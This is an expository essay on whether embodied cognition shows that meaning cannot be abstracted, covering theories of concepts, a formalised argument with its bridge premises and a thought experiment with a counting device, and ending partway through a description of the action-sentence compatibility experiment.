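# Whether embodied cognition shows that meaning cannot be abstracted

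## Embodied cognition and the claim that meaning cannot be abstracted

Embodied cognition is a family of theories holding that thinking depends on the body's systems for perception, action and feeling. The name dates from the 1980s and now covers work in psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and robotics. Much of that work is about concepts, which a mind uses to sort things into kinds and reason about those kinds. For example, the concept DOG (psychologists write concepts in capitals) lets a person recognise an unfamiliar animal as a dog and expect it to bark. According to embodied theories, people understand the word "dog" partly by using the same systems they use to see, hear and pat dogs.

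Some people go further and argue that if understanding always depends on a particular body in a particular situation, then nobody can separate meaning from bodies and situations, and no abstraction exists that all minds could share. "All minds" here covers animals and machines, including language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and have no body. But "meaning cannot be abstracted" has at least four readings, and embodied theorists disagree about which are true.

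### Concepts as amodal symbols

Embodied theories developed in response to an older view of thought, which cognitive scientists began borrowing from logic, statistics and computer science in the mid-twentieth century. In this view, the senses produce a perceptual state, and the mind then translates part of that state into an inner code, a step called transduction. The code's symbols are amodal, meaning they belong to no sensory or motor system, unlike modal representations such as visual memories.

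*Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999) gives some standard examples of amodal representations. CHAIR might be a list of features, such as seat, back and legs. A thought about a horse eating hay might be a structure with one slot for the eater and another for the eaten. Theorists write these structures in words, but they suppose that the mind uses symbols closely related to words. Like words, these symbols are arbitrary. The word "blue" looks no more like "green" than like "red", and the same is true of the amodal symbols for the three colours, however similar two of the colours may look.

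Arbitrary symbols make abstraction fairly easy. Printing the word "cup" in larger type, for example, doesn't make it refer to a larger cup. A symbol's physical form makes no difference as long as the symbol keeps its conventional links to the world and to other symbols. Barsalou traces functionalism to this property. Functionalists hold that a mind is like software, which can be described without knowing the hardware. If functionalism is right, the same basic symbol system runs in all normal humans despite their biological differences, and there is no obvious reason it couldn't run in something that isn't human.

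Amodal theorists had good reasons for their view. Amodal symbols can explain how people distinguish a kind from its members, combine ideas into new thoughts, draw inferences, and think about things nobody can see, and Barsalou agrees that any rival theory must explain these abilities too. He objects that nobody had explained how transduction works or found it in the brain, or explained how the symbols get connected back to the things they are about (the symbol grounding problem). He also points out that the amodal view is recent. For some two thousand years, from Aristotle to Locke and Hume, philosophers mostly took thought to consist of something like images.

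### Abstract thought as bodily metaphor

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson developed the best-known embodied alternative, first in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and then more fully in *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999). In *Explaining Embodied Cognition Results*, Lakoff (2012) says he was converted in the summer of 1975, when he heard four talks at Berkeley. One of them was about colour. Green light has the same wavelengths whether or not anyone is looking, but the colour green also depends on cones in the retina and the neural circuitry behind them, so the external world alone cannot account for what "green" means.

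The concept RUNNING might be expected to draw on the experience of running, but Lakoff calls it surprising that abstract concepts are bodily too. He describes two ways this happens. One is through cognitive primitives, which are small schemas such as a container with an inside and an outside, a path from a source to a goal, or a push against resistance. He takes them to be universal, and either present at birth or early to develop. People use them in seeing and moving, and also in language. They also support inferences. For example, if the ring is in the box and the box is in the drawer, the ring is in the drawer.

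The other route is the primary metaphor. When affectionate parents hold a child, the child feels affection and warmth together. Two brain regions repeatedly fire together, which strengthens the connections between them, so that years later a greeting can be "warm". This process starts before the child can talk. Lakoff thinks the metaphor runs only from temperature to affection because the brain is always computing temperature and only sometimes computing affection. A conceptual metaphor in this sense is a mapping between two domains of thought that carries inferences from one to the other, and figures of speech are only its expression in language. Simple metaphors combine into complex ones. For example, "actions are motions" and "purposes are destinations" combine into the idea of a life as a journey on which one can get lost. Lakoff extends the account to morality, politics and mathematics.

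Lakoff and Johnson hold that some concepts are literal, such as TREE, GRASP (with the hand) and IN (of places), but that abstract reasoning relies on metaphor. From this they conclude, in a passage of their 1999 book quoted in the blogger lukeprog's essay *Living Metaphorically*, that people have no "fully autonomous faculty of reason" separate from bodily capacities such as perception and movement. They argue that reason uses these capacities and grows out of them.

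In the handbook chapter *Embodiment*, the linguist Bergen distinguishes two claims. Developmental embodiment is the claim that people build their concepts out of perceptual, motor and emotional experience as they grow up. Online embodiment is the claim that the links to such experience remain in use afterwards, so that an adult who thinks about justice still uses machinery for perceiving or moving. The two claims posit different mechanisms and call for different evidence. A person might need a body to acquire the concept of justice but not to think about justice later.

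### Concepts as simulators

Barsalou starts from perception. Someone walks around a car and attends to the doors, then the wheels, then the view under the bonnet. Memory keeps a partial record of each, in the same brain systems that perceived it, and ties the records together in a spatial layout. It also stores sounds, the feel of the pedal, and perhaps mild excitement at the engine's power. Later cars add their own records to the layout. When the person thinks about a car that isn't there, some of this material becomes active again. Simulation is this partial re-running of perception, action or feeling while thinking about something absent. Barsalou (2003) later summarised the disagreement with the older view as a contrast between transduction and re-enactment.

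Barsalou calls the stored material, together with the capacity to run it, a simulator, and in his theory a concept is a simulator. A single simulator can produce endlessly many simulations, each a different way of thinking about the same kind of thing. The simulator for chairs, for example, can produce simulations of a kitchen chair, a dentist's chair, or a chair that someone is about to stand on. The simulations are sketchy, often biased, and mostly unconscious. A person has an adequate concept of chairs once they can simulate the range of experiences with chairs that is common in their culture.

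"Perceptual" has a broader meaning in this theory than in ordinary speech. It includes the felt position of one's limbs and introspection, so attention can pick out an emotion, or an act of remembering or comparing, just as it picks out a wheel. Barsalou relies heavily on this broader meaning, since he builds abstract concepts out of attended parts of simulated events, including events inside the mind. He doesn't think metaphor alone can produce them. Somebody who knows only that anger is like hot liquid exploding from a container hardly knows what anger is, and the liquid can't map onto anger unless the person already has some direct grasp of anger. The two founding versions of the embodied view therefore differ on how abstract thought works, but both accept that it exists and that a theory ought to explain it.

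### The range from strong to weak embodiment

Other theorists give the body a larger role than this, or a much smaller one. *Coming of age*, a review by Meteyard, Rodriguez Cuadrado and colleagues, arranges theories of word meaning by how much of a word's meaning is sensory and motor information under each theory.

Vittorio Gallese and Lakoff's theory is a strong version of embodied cognition. It holds that people use the same neural tissue to perform an action, imagine it and understand language about it, with no separate store of meanings. Understanding "grasp" therefore means simulating a grasp without moving the hand. It follows that someone who lost the relevant sensorimotor systems (those for perception or the control of movement) would also lose the word's meaning. Rolf Zwaan's account of reading as vicarious experience is closely related.

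Weak embodiment holds that sensorimotor information is part of a word's meaning, but that the brain processes it first. An example is the Featural and Unitary Semantic Space hypothesis of Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues, in which the mind binds different kinds of features, such as visual and motor ones, into a further representation for each word. Meteyard and colleagues expect these representations to be next to the primary sensory and motor areas, which process raw experience. Some abstraction therefore happens within the sensorimotor information itself. Meteyard and colleagues place Barsalou's 1999 theory on the border between weak and strong embodiment. It seems weak in that the stored records are selections from experience, but strong in that reading a sentence involves full simulations.

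The reviewers call the next category secondary embodiment. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza hold that the concept itself is amodal, and that activity spreads from it into sensory and motor systems when a person brings a particular instance to mind. Without those systems the concept would be impoverished and isolated, but it would still exist. The theory of Karalyn Patterson, Timothy Rogers and colleagues, in which an amodal hub at the front of the temporal lobes maps between sights, sounds and movements, also belongs here. A theory can therefore be classed as "embodied" in this scheme even though its concepts are amodal.

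Willem Levelt's theory of speech and Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais's Latent Semantic Analysis are not embodied at all. Levelt's theory treats words as whole symbols, and Latent Semantic Analysis computes a word's meaning from the other words that appear around it in text.

Some embodied thinkers don't fit on the line because they reject inner representations of the world entirely. Meteyard and colleagues leave them aside, arguing that a word must be able to stand for a coffee cup in another room, or for a unicorn, and that this requires some capacity to represent things independently of context.

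### Vehicle, content and universal abstraction

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a thought, which is the physical state that carries it, from its content, which is what the thought is about. The spoken word "seven" and the numeral 7 in ink are different vehicles with the same content.

Amodal and embodied theorists disagree about how closely a symbol's vehicle, the form that carries its content, is tied to that content. For an amodal theorist, the vehicle can vary freely without changing the content, as the word "cup" can vary in size and typeface. Barsalou thinks that, under many conditions, changing the vehicle of a perceptual symbol changes its content. For example, rotating the perceptual symbol for a cup produces the thought of a tipped cup, and separating the handle from the symbol produces the thought of a broken one. He infers that intelligent systems with different perceptual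 systems may develop different conceptual systems, and that their symbols may pick out different structure in the world.

A universal abstraction is an abstraction whose content stays the same across senses, contexts, bodies, languages and kinds of learner. Because the definition concerns only content, two minds could share a universal abstraction while representing it in quite different ways, just as two people can hold the same number in mind when one pictures dots and the other hears a word. Some people draw the larger conclusion from embodied cognition that universal abstractions do not exist.

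### Four readings of the claim

"Meaning cannot be abstracted" could be any of these:

1. Format: no concept exists outside sensorimotor systems.
2. Context: no concept has a stable core that stays the same from one occasion to the next.
3. Sharing: no concept is the same for minds with different bodies or cultures.
4. Learning: no learner without a body can acquire a concept.

The claim about format concerns the vehicles that carry content. The claim about context concerns content within one mind, the claim about sharing concerns content between minds, and the claim about learning concerns where content can come from. The concept MORE THAN shows how different these four claims are. It is about as abstract as an everyday concept gets, since it applies to sugar, noise, votes and patience.

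On the format reading, the mental representation a person uses when thinking "more than" is entirely sensorimotor. One candidate is Lakoff and Johnson's primary metaphor More Is Up, as in "prices are high", which maps quantity onto height and is based on the experience of watching a pile or fluid rise as more is added. Barsalou's theory suggests another. He lists comparison among the inner operations that attention can pick out, so MORE THAN might be a record of what comparing is like, with the things compared filtered out. Such a record counts as sensorimotor only if introspection is included alongside the senses, as it is in his theory. Mahon and Caramazza would reject the format reading. For them, a rising level might come to mind with the thought, but the concept would be something else.

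According to the context reading, one person's uses of MORE THAN express different thoughts with no common core. Suppose someone thinks that there is more coffee in this mug than in that one, that one knee hurts more than the other, and that there are more primes below 100 than below 50. The coffee might bring to mind a visible level, the knee a feeling, and the primes perhaps only digits. The psychologists Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott hold a similar view, that nobody represents the same concept twice. Barsalou holds that concepts are stable even though simulations vary, because a single simulator produces all the simulations of a concept. Embodied theorists can therefore either accept or reject the context reading.

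A being that grew up in free fall, where a poured liquid drifts off as a ball and has no level to rise, would have no occasion to form the metaphor More Is Up. It could still compare one ball of water with another. But on the sharing reading, its concept of the larger amount would differ from the human one, even if it always reached for the bigger ball. Neither founding theory claims that human beings' concepts differ this much from one another. Lakoff expects primary metaphors to recur across cultures wherever the underlying experiences regularly occur together, and everywhere on Earth piles rise as things are added to them. Barsalou allows for small differences, since even people with normal colour vision discriminate colours slightly differently and so presumably simulate the yellow of a banana a little differently. But he thinks that most humans have roughly the same perceptual mechanisms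 and hence roughly the same concepts.

The learning reading concerns how anyone acquires the concept MORE THAN. If the concept comes from seeing levels rise, or from feeling one weight pull harder than another, then a system that only reads about prices being high has been exposed to the metaphor's wording but has had none of the experience that produced it. On this reading, such a system cannot have the concept, however well it handles the sentences. This adds to Bergen's developmental embodiment the claim that a body is the only way to acquire the concept, rather than just the usual way for humans. The learning reading doesn't depend on the format reading. A person could learn MORE THAN from piles and fluids and end up with an amodal symbol for it, which is roughly what one would expect on Patterson and Rogers's theory, where experience in the separate modalities gives rise to the amodal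 hub.

### Three problems with abstract concepts

The philosopher Guy Dove starts by assuming that people do have abstract concepts and asks what difficulties these pose for embodied theories. He answers that researchers had been using "abstract" for three separate problems.

He calls one of them generalization. People apply the concept DOG to dogs they have never met, and they move from PUG to the broader concepts DOG and MAMMAL. A theory that starts from records of particular sights and sounds has to explain how people form a category that includes both bats and whales.

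The problem of flexibility is that people seem to draw on their sensorimotor systems more on some occasions than on others, even for the same word. For example, "grasped" describes a hand movement in "the daughter grasped the flowers" but not in "the public grasped the idea." An embodied theory has to explain when understanding the word involves the sensorimotor systems for the hand and when it doesn't.

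The problem of disembodiment arises with concepts like ODD NUMBER, JUSTICE and TRUTH, where it is hard to see what a sensory or motor record could be a record of. The problem of generalization is different, because MAMMAL is very general but every mammal, unlike an odd number, can be seen and touched. Anna Borghi and Ferdinand Binkofski, who drew this distinction before Dove, think that only concepts whose instances can't be perceived pose a real problem, while Dove thinks both kinds do.

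He suspects that one theory may not solve all three problems. Metaphor may help explain JUSTICE, but it doesn't explain how people get from PUG to MAMMAL, which involves no metaphor. The emotional colouring of many abstract words has the same limitation. He thinks theories with an amodal hub and modal spokes might help with each problem, though he finds them underspecified so far.

The concept MORE THAN raises all three. It applies to pairs of things that nobody has compared before, and it is more general than TALLER, LOUDER and HEAVIER. Understanding "more water" may involve vision in a way that understanding "more reasonable" does not. MORE THAN also names a relation, and no one ever sees a relation apart from the things it relates.

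Dove's problems correspond only partly to the four readings. Generalization and disembodiment mainly challenge the format reading, because anyone who holds that concepts are purely sensorimotor has to build both MAMMAL and ODD NUMBER from sensorimotor material. Disembodiment also bears on the learning reading: if truth has no look or feel, a defender of that reading has to explain what a body contributes to learning about it. Flexibility bears on the context reading, which predicts that concepts vary from one occasion to the next. But if people sometimes understand a concept without its sensorimotor part, that is a problem for the format reading.

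None of Dove's three problems corresponds to the sharing reading, because all three concern how a single human mind manages its abstract concepts. Testing whether a second mind with a different body or language has the same concept MORE THAN would require comparing the two minds.

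## Writing the argument out and checking whether it is valid

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. Most research on embodied cognition concerns premises, such as whether people use their motor systems to understand verbs. If the argument is invalid, researchers could confirm every premise and the conclusion would still lack support.

### The argument in eight steps

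Written out in full, the argument against universal abstraction runs as follows:

1. People learn the concepts that researchers have studied through their sensorimotor systems.
2. People also use those systems when they think with these concepts.
3. So these concepts consist of sensorimotor states.
4. So the content of these concepts depends on the body and situation of the person who has them.
5. So the content of every human concept depends on a body and a situation.
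6. So the content of every concept, in any mind, depends on a body and a situation.
7. So no universal abstraction exists.
8. So no universal abstraction is possible.

Steps 1 and 2 are the evidence, and the rest is inference. "Depends" means here that with a different body or situation the content would be different. On that meaning step 7 does follow from step 6, because the content of a universal abstraction would have to stay the same when the body changed. The other inferences all have gaps. To close a gap, the argument needs a bridge premise, an unstated assumption that gets it from its evidence to its conclusion. There are six of these:

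- Constitution (step 2 to step 3): if a bodily system takes part whenever a person uses a concept, the concept consists of that system's states.
- Origin (step 1 to step 4): if a person learned a concept through a particular body, its content depends on that body.
- Vehicle (step 3 to step 4): if a concept consists of states of a particular body, its content depends on that body.
- All Concepts (step 4 to step 5): what is true of the concepts researchers have studied is true of every human concept.
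- All Minds (step 5 to step 6): what is true of human concepts is true of the concepts of any mind.
- Necessity (step 7 to step 8): if no universal abstraction exists, none could.

We can reach step 4 using either Origin or Vehicle. We need Constitution only if we rely on Vehicle, because relying on Origin lets us skip step 3.

### Taking part and coming from

A calculator's screen changes whenever the calculator adds, but a chip does the adding and would still do it if the screen broke. Anyone who uses Constitution needs a reason to think that the sensory and motor activity accompanying concepts isn't like the screen. Weiskopf, in *Embodied cognition and linguistic comprehension*, accuses embodied theorists of confusing what a mental capacity consists of with what merely accompanies it. On the traditional view, which he thinks is closer to the truth, language and thought are closely linked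 to perception and movement but don't consist of them. Someone who hears "The dog is growling" may picture the dog and start planning an escape, but could do both after understanding the sentence.

Some embodied theorists assert step 3 instead of inferring it. Reinboth and Farkaš (2022), in *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts*, report Gallese and Lakoff's view that the simulation of grasping is the concept of grasping. This is a legitimate hypothesis, but activity in motor areas can't favour it over a theory on which the activity comes after understanding, since both predict the activity. Evidence about which abilities people lose when those areas fail would be more useful.

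Origin avoids this problem, but many people who accept that concepts come from experience would reject it. Reinboth and Farkaš think that people ultimately acquire all their concepts by interacting with the world, directly through action, perception and emotion, and indirectly through language and other people. They call the result grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol to the things it is about. They also think people abstract, which they define as deriving general regularities from specific examples. So they accept a broad form of step 1 without taking it as a reason to deny abstraction.

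Green and Vervaeke (1997) found a related mistake in one of Lakoff's own arguments. Lakoff had claimed that "objectivists", who accept only facts that are independent of human cognition, can't accept facts about universities or marriage, because universities and marriages wouldn't exist without minds. Green and Vervaeke reply that Lakoff changes the meaning of "independent" partway through the argument. Universities couldn't exist without minds, but whether a given person works at one doesn't depend on what any particular observer believes.

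"Depends on the body" can shift in meaning in the same way. Even if nobody without hands and eyes would have formed a certain concept, it doesn't follow that a different body would have changed what the concept is about. A child who learned to count on her fingers will count eight planets, just as she would if she had learned with beads.

### A device that pictures dots

Vehicle looks more plausible than Origin, because the form of a picture affects what it shows. In Barsalou's example, rotating a perceptual symbol for a cup makes it represent a tipped cup. We can test whether Vehicle holds in general by imagining a device for which steps 1 to 3 are undoubtedly true.

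The device has a camera, a microphone and a program that reads text. The camera feeds a grid of cells, and a cell lights up wherever there is an object, so a tray of beans appears as a pattern of dots. The device learned to compare quantities by picking which of two trays held more beans, while a trainer corrected its mistakes. It can also light the same cells when the trays are gone, which is simulation in Barsalou's sense.

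To compare two quantities, the device represents one as dots on the left half of the grid and the other as dots on the right half. It removes one dot from each side at a time until one side is empty. If the other side still has dots, the device answers that the quantity on that side was larger. When it hears nine strokes of a high bell and six of a low one, it lights a dot for each stroke, pairs them off and has three left over on the high side. When it reads that there are 25 primes below 100 and 15 below 50, it lights 25 dots and 15 dots, and ten remain. The device has no other way to compare quantities, so if someone disconnects the grid, it can no longer work out whether nine is more than six.

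If we replace "people" with "the device", the first three steps are true. The device learned to compare by seeing, it uses its visual system every time, and its comparing consists entirely of what happens on the grid. Yet it judges correctly for things it sees, hears and reads about.

Imagine another device that has no camera and learned from pebbles falling on two rows of pressure pads. It learned by copying a teacher, without being corrected. It compares two quantities by pressing pads and pairing them off, whereas the first device lights dots and pairs those off. The two devices agree about every pair of quantities. Both infer that if there are more beans than bells, and more bells than primes, there are more beans than primes. They judge the same relation even though they differ in body, history and the vehicles they use.

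So step 4 is false of them, although steps 1 to 3 are true. If these devices were the only minds, MORE THAN would be a universal abstraction. The argument is therefore invalid without Origin or Vehicle, and neither premise is true as a general rule.

Both devices make judgements about the bells, even though one uses dots and the other uses pads. Suppose the two bells ring nine times each and the microphone misses a stroke of the low one. The grid shows nine dots for the high bell and eight for the low one, and the device answers that the high bell rang more. That answer is a mistake because it is a judgement about the bells, whereas a judgement about the dots would be correct. A critic could still insist that the device means nothing by its answers, but that would be a further premise about what meaning requires, and steps 1 to 3 don't supply it.

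The device's concept is narrower than the one people have. The device can only compare things it can count or measure in units, so it can compare amounts of coffee in millilitres but not degrees of patience or knee pain. It is also not evidence of how people compare quantities. But the example only has to show that the premises could be true while the conclusion is false, and one shared abstraction is enough for that.

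### Berkeley's case against Locke

Philosophers were already arguing around 1700 about whether a picture of one particular thing can stand for many. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, describes a child whose ideas of its nurse and its mother are like pictures of those two people. As the child meets other people, it notices what they have in common and forms the idea of MAN by leaving out whatever is peculiar to Peter, James, Mary or Jane. By leaving out more, it forms ANIMAL, which keeps body, life, sense and spontaneous motion but has no particular shape, and eventually BEING. In Locke's account, a more general idea is always part of the less general ones that fall under it.

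Locke admitted that general ideas are hard to form. The general idea of a triangle, he wrote, must be "neither equilateral, equicrural, nor scalenon, but all and none of these at once". Equicrural and scalenon are old words for isosceles and scalene. Berkeley considered Locke's account of abstraction the best available and made it his target, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*.

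Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*, reported that he couldn't find such an idea in his own mind. He could imagine a man with two heads, or a hand separated from its body, but any hand he imagined had a particular shape and colour. He said he could separate things in thought only if they could exist apart, so he had no idea of motion without a moving body, or of motion that was neither fast nor slow. He also thought it absurd that two children would each have to assemble an idea full of contradictions before they could chat about their sugar-plums.

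Berkeley says explicitly that he denies only abstract general ideas, not all general ideas. His view could easily be taken for an early version of the argument in eight steps, but he does not conclude that there is no general thought because every idea is a particular image. When a geometer draws a black line an inch long and shows how to cut it in half, the line is particular, but it stands for all lines, and the demonstration holds for all of them. The line is general because of what it represents, not what it is like. Fasko and West (2024), in *Introduction*, their opening chapter to a volume on Berkeley's doctrine of signs, point out that a great deal of everyday discourse relies on the same pattern, in which something people can perceive stands for something else.

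Berkeley then asks how anyone can know that a proof about one triangle holds for the rest. Suppose a geometer looks at a right-angled isosceles triangle while proving that its angles add up to two right angles. No step of the proof mentions the right angle or the equal sides, so the proof also holds for triangles without them. Berkeley concedes that a person may consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles or sides. "So far he may abstract", Berkeley writes, though he still denies that anyone can form Locke's contradictory idea.

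His point about proofs is a good way to tell whether a thinker who uses pictures also has an abstraction. The dot device works entirely in pictures, but it has an abstraction because its procedure for pairing dots off doesn't depend on where the dots are or how bright they are. A device that compared how much of the grid each group covered would also work entirely in pictures, but it would not have an abstraction. It would do well on most trays of beans and go wrong on a tray where a few beans were widely scattered.

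### How Barsalou gets abstraction from attention

Berkeley's concession that people can attend to some features and ignore others is close to the central mechanism of Barsalou's theory. When someone looks at a ball, neurons in the visual system respond to its shape, colour, texture and position, partly in separate channels. Attending to the shape selects the neurons that represent it and filters out most of the activity for everything else. Memory then stores a record of the selected part, because people tend to remember what they attend to. This record is schematic from the start, so the mind doesn't have to store a complete picture and later erase the colour.

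The next time the person sees a ball, the earlier record comes to mind and guides attention to the same aspects of the new one. Barsalou (2015) describes the same process for bicycles, in which attention isolates the relevant information and the brain integrates it with information from bicycles encountered before. The result is a simulator, and a new object counts as a member of the kind if the simulator can produce a simulation that fits it. The person can also put back what attention filtered out, for instance by adding colour and texture to the bare shape of a ball to imagine a smooth yellow one.

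In answer to Berkeley's challenge about triangles, Barsalou grants that a conscious image of a triangle may need a particular orientation. But perceptual symbols are unconscious patterns of neural activity, and the neurons for a shape can be active while no neurons for an orientation are. If some neurons respond to a line whatever its length, position or orientation, and others respond to a corner whatever its angle, then three of one kind, suitably connected to three of the other, would represent every triangle at once. Because this representation leaves the angles and lengths unspecified, it avoids the contradiction in Locke's triangle, which had to be scalene and isosceles and neither.

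Relations work in a similar way. When someone sees a balloon above a cloud, they can attend to the two regions of space and filter out what occupies them. This leaves a schema for ABOVE, which they can fill with any two objects. The schema for BELOW has the same two regions, with attention on the lower one.

Barsalou's harder case is an everyday sense of TRUTH. A person hears that there is a balloon above a cloud outside, simulates the scene, looks out and finds that the simulation fits what they see. After many such episodes with different subject matter, they can attend to what the episodes share, which is that a simulation fitted a situation, and form a concept that isn't tied to any particular subject. If the simulation doesn't fit, they have an instance of falsity. Barsalou thinks these experiences start in infancy, when a baby expects food or comfort and either gets it or doesn't.

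This is learned abstraction. The representation is acquired from examples, keeps what they share, and works on new cases that differ in everything else. The theory includes this kind of abstraction even though it holds that concepts consist of perceptual records, so an embodied theorist can accept step 3 and still allow for abstraction.

Barsalou acknowledges that his account doesn't explain why attention selects some features and ignores others, or how abstraction establishes knowledge of categories, though he adds that other theories haven't explained these things either. This gap matters because if a child must already know that the number of sides is what counts before she can attend to it, she seems to need the concept TRIANGLE in order to acquire it. This particular abstraction is also limited, because neurons that respond to visible lines won't respond to a wooden triangle felt in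 the hand. To get one concept that covers both, the brain has to link records from sight and touch. Barsalou allows for such links in what he calls association areas, but he denies that amodal symbols ever fully replace the perceptual records.

His treatment of TRUTH also casts doubt on All Concepts. The strongest claims about sensorimotor systems concern concrete concepts such as GRASP. Reinboth and Farkaš report that Gallese and Lakoff claim sensorimotor information is enough at least for these. But candidates for universal abstraction tend to be concepts such as MORE THAN, ODD NUMBER and TRUTH. Löhr (2018), in *Embodied cognition and abstract concepts*, notes that the main objection to embodied theories is that they can't explain such concepts, and complains that critics usually take this objection for granted. He thinks the proposed solutions look better once we separate different versions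 of the objection.

Who is right about this hardly matters to the eight-step argument. If embodied theories can't explain TRUTH, nobody can use them to show that its content depends on a body, and step 5 has no support. If they explain it as Barsalou does, they explain it as an abstraction.

### An exchange about pointing

All Minds and Necessity came up in a 2013 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where many contributors write about artificial intelligence. One commenter began with words such as "this", "near", "soon" and "there", whose meaning depends on where and when the speaker is talking. People point with a finger, their eyes or their chin for much the same purpose. The commenter concluded that a robot that could neither point nor detect pointing would misunderstand a great deal and couldn't communicate fluently.

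A critic asked whether understanding "soon" or "far" requires humanlike fingers, and added that a robot detects gestures with software that interprets its sensory input, so the shape of its body needn't matter. The commenter then restricted the claim to humans and wrote "I couldn't possibly guess" about whether all possible minds need such a mechanism. The critic answered that this was the entire question, since the thread had started with what robots and AI systems would need.

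They also disagreed about what "there" shows. According to the commenter, speakers of European languages locate "there" relative to their own bodies, speakers of some Native American languages use compass directions, and other cultures use a landmark such as a river. The commenter thought this showed that culture adds something to a bodily foundation. The critic thought it was evidence against that foundation, because if people with the same fingers end up with such different systems, fingers can't do much to determine the concept.

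The place that "there" refers to changes from one use to the next, but a listener can find it each time by the same rule of working out what place the speaker is indicating. A robot without a camera would often fail to find it, and so would a person wearing a blindfold. Both lack information about where someone is pointing, so their failure doesn't show that they lack a concept. The commenter's practical advice about robots may well be sound for that reason, but it doesn't support any conclusion about which concepts a robot could have.

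Another participant said they had understood the whole description of these gestures without seeing the writer's body. The commenter replied that readers could visualise the gestures from memories of past interactions, and cited evidence that children blind from birth gesture when they talk, although they have never seen anyone do it, and that adults gesture on the telephone. The participant pointed out that all of this concerns humans. To reach a conclusion about intelligence in general, the commenter would also have to show that human intelligence is the only possible kind, that it can only develop by growing up in a human body, and that a simulated body would not be enough. The participant added that birds and insects were the only things that could fly under their own power until people built aircraft.

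The comparison with flight doesn't refute Necessity. Aircraft can fly without feathers but not without lift, so a defender could say that a body is to meaning what lift is to flight. To show this, they would need a theory of what meaning is, as engineers have a theory of flight. More observations of people wouldn't be enough, just as more observations of birds couldn't have shown that feathers were necessary.

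### What each reading needs

The four readings of "meaning cannot be abstracted" need different bridge premises. In the table, each reading is a claim about all minds and about what is possible. A defender who only wants to make a claim about actual people can drop All Minds and Necessity.

| Reading | Bridge premises |
|---|---|
| Format: no concept exists outside sensorimotor systems | Constitution, All Concepts, All Minds, Necessity |
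| Context: no concept has a stable core from one occasion to the next | Constitution, Vehicle, All Concepts, All Minds, Necessity |
| Sharing: no concept is the same for minds with different bodies or cultures | Either Origin or both Constitution and Vehicle, then All Concepts, All Minds, Necessity |
| Learning: no learner without a body can acquire a concept | All Concepts, All Minds, Necessity |

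The context reading also needs evidence that the vehicle of a concept changes between occasions. A concept's origin doesn't provide that evidence. The way a person learned MORE THAN stays the same from one day to the next, so it can't explain why the concept would change.

On the learning reading, the argument depends almost entirely on All Minds. Combined with step 1, it amounts to assuming that every mind learns its concepts through sensorimotor systems, as people do. Someone who doubts that learning concepts requires a body has no reason to accept that assumption.

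The format reading doesn't rule out universal abstraction. It is true of the dot device, which has no concepts outside its visual system yet shares the concept MORE THAN with a device that can't see. So even proving the format reading would not support the conclusion in step 8.

### The strongest valid version

A defender of the argument can improve on the eight steps. They don't have to show that concepts consist entirely of sensorimotor states, or that people use their sensorimotor systems on every occasion. The following version is valid and avoids both claims:

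1. In any possible mind, sensorimotor experience determines at least part of the content of every concept.
2. For every concept, there could be two minds whose bodies give them different experience of the kind that determines its content.
3. Whenever that experience differs, the content differs.
4. A universal abstraction would have the same content in both minds.
5. So no universal abstraction is possible.

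Premise 4 follows from the definition of a universal abstraction, so the argument rests on the other three.

Independent evidence supports premise 1 for concrete concepts in people, but studies of humans can't establish it for every concept in any possible mind. One could make the broader claim true by definition, for instance by reserving the word "concept" for Barsalou's simulators. Then a system that had only ever read text would have no concepts. But this wouldn't settle the dispute, because people who disagree would ask whether the system has something else that sorts things into kinds and supports the same reasoning.

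Premise 2 is easy to accept for GREEN, since an animal without the cones in a human retina would experience green things differently. For MORE THAN, it is harder to say which experience determines the content. If it is the experience of pairing things off and having some left over, any creature that can tell one item from the next could have it, including the being in free fall that never sees a level rise. If it includes how the items look or sound, bodies do differ in the relevant way, but the argument then depends on whether these differences affect the content.

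Premise 3 assumes that different experiences produce different content. Experience could determine content without this being true, just as two numbers determine their sum even though 7 + 5 and 8 + 4 both equal 12. Learned abstractions are similar, because many different sets of examples can lead to the same abstraction. Applying premise 3 to every concept therefore assumes that experiences from different bodies never lead to the same content, which is the conclusion in slightly different words.

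A defender might support premise 3 with the theory that a concept's content includes everything its owner has stored about the kind. Any difference in experience, however small, would then make a difference to content. This theory gives premise 3 some independent support, but it also implies far more than the defender wanted. Two people with identical bodies who had seen different cars would have different concepts of a car, and each would have a new concept after seeing more cars. Universal abstraction would be impossible, but so would sharing a concept with one's twin, and bodies would play no special role in either result.

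Barsalou, however, thinks people with different simulators can still have much the same concept if each can simulate the other's way of thinking about the category. In an unpublished study he mentions, people described the same category in very different ways but almost always accepted one another's descriptions as correct.

The argument is stronger if its conclusion is limited to certain concepts. Premise 3 is plausible for colours, tastes and warmth, where the experience seems to be a large part of what the concept is about. A defender can argue that minds with sufficiently different bodies wouldn't share these concepts, and the dot device is not evidence against that. To extend the argument to MORE THAN, the defender would need to show that bodily differences change the judgements themselves. For example, they might find two creatures that both compare amounts competently but draw different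 conclusions from "there is more here than there" because one has hands and the other has fins.

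## Checking whether sensory and motor systems are active during understanding

Step 2 of the argument is that people use their sensorimotor systems when they think with the concepts researchers have studied. Psychologists test this by timing people's responses to words and sentences, and neuroscientists by recording brain activity while people read or listen.

### The action-sentence compatibility task

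If people understand "Art handed you the pen" by simulating the event, they partly re-run a movement toward the body. That should make it easier to start a real movement toward the body and harder to start one away from it. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak tested this prediction in 2002. The task usually goes like this:

1. The participant holds down the middle button of three, which lie in a line running away from the body. A sentence then appears on a screen or starts to play.
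2. The sentence describes a transfer toward the participant ("Art handed you the pen"), describes a transfer away ("You handed Art the pen"), or makes no sense ("Art the pen handed you").
3. If the sentence makes sense, the participant lets go of the middle button and presses one of the other two. The experimenter decides which, so "sensible" sometimes means moving the hand toward the body and sometimes means moving it away.
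4. A computer records how long the participant took to let go.

The action-sentence compatibility effect is the finding that people let go of the start button sooner when the sentence describes movement in the same direction as their response. The effect depends on the combination of sentence and response (an interaction), so it can't arise just because one kind of sentence is easier to understand or one button is easier to reach.

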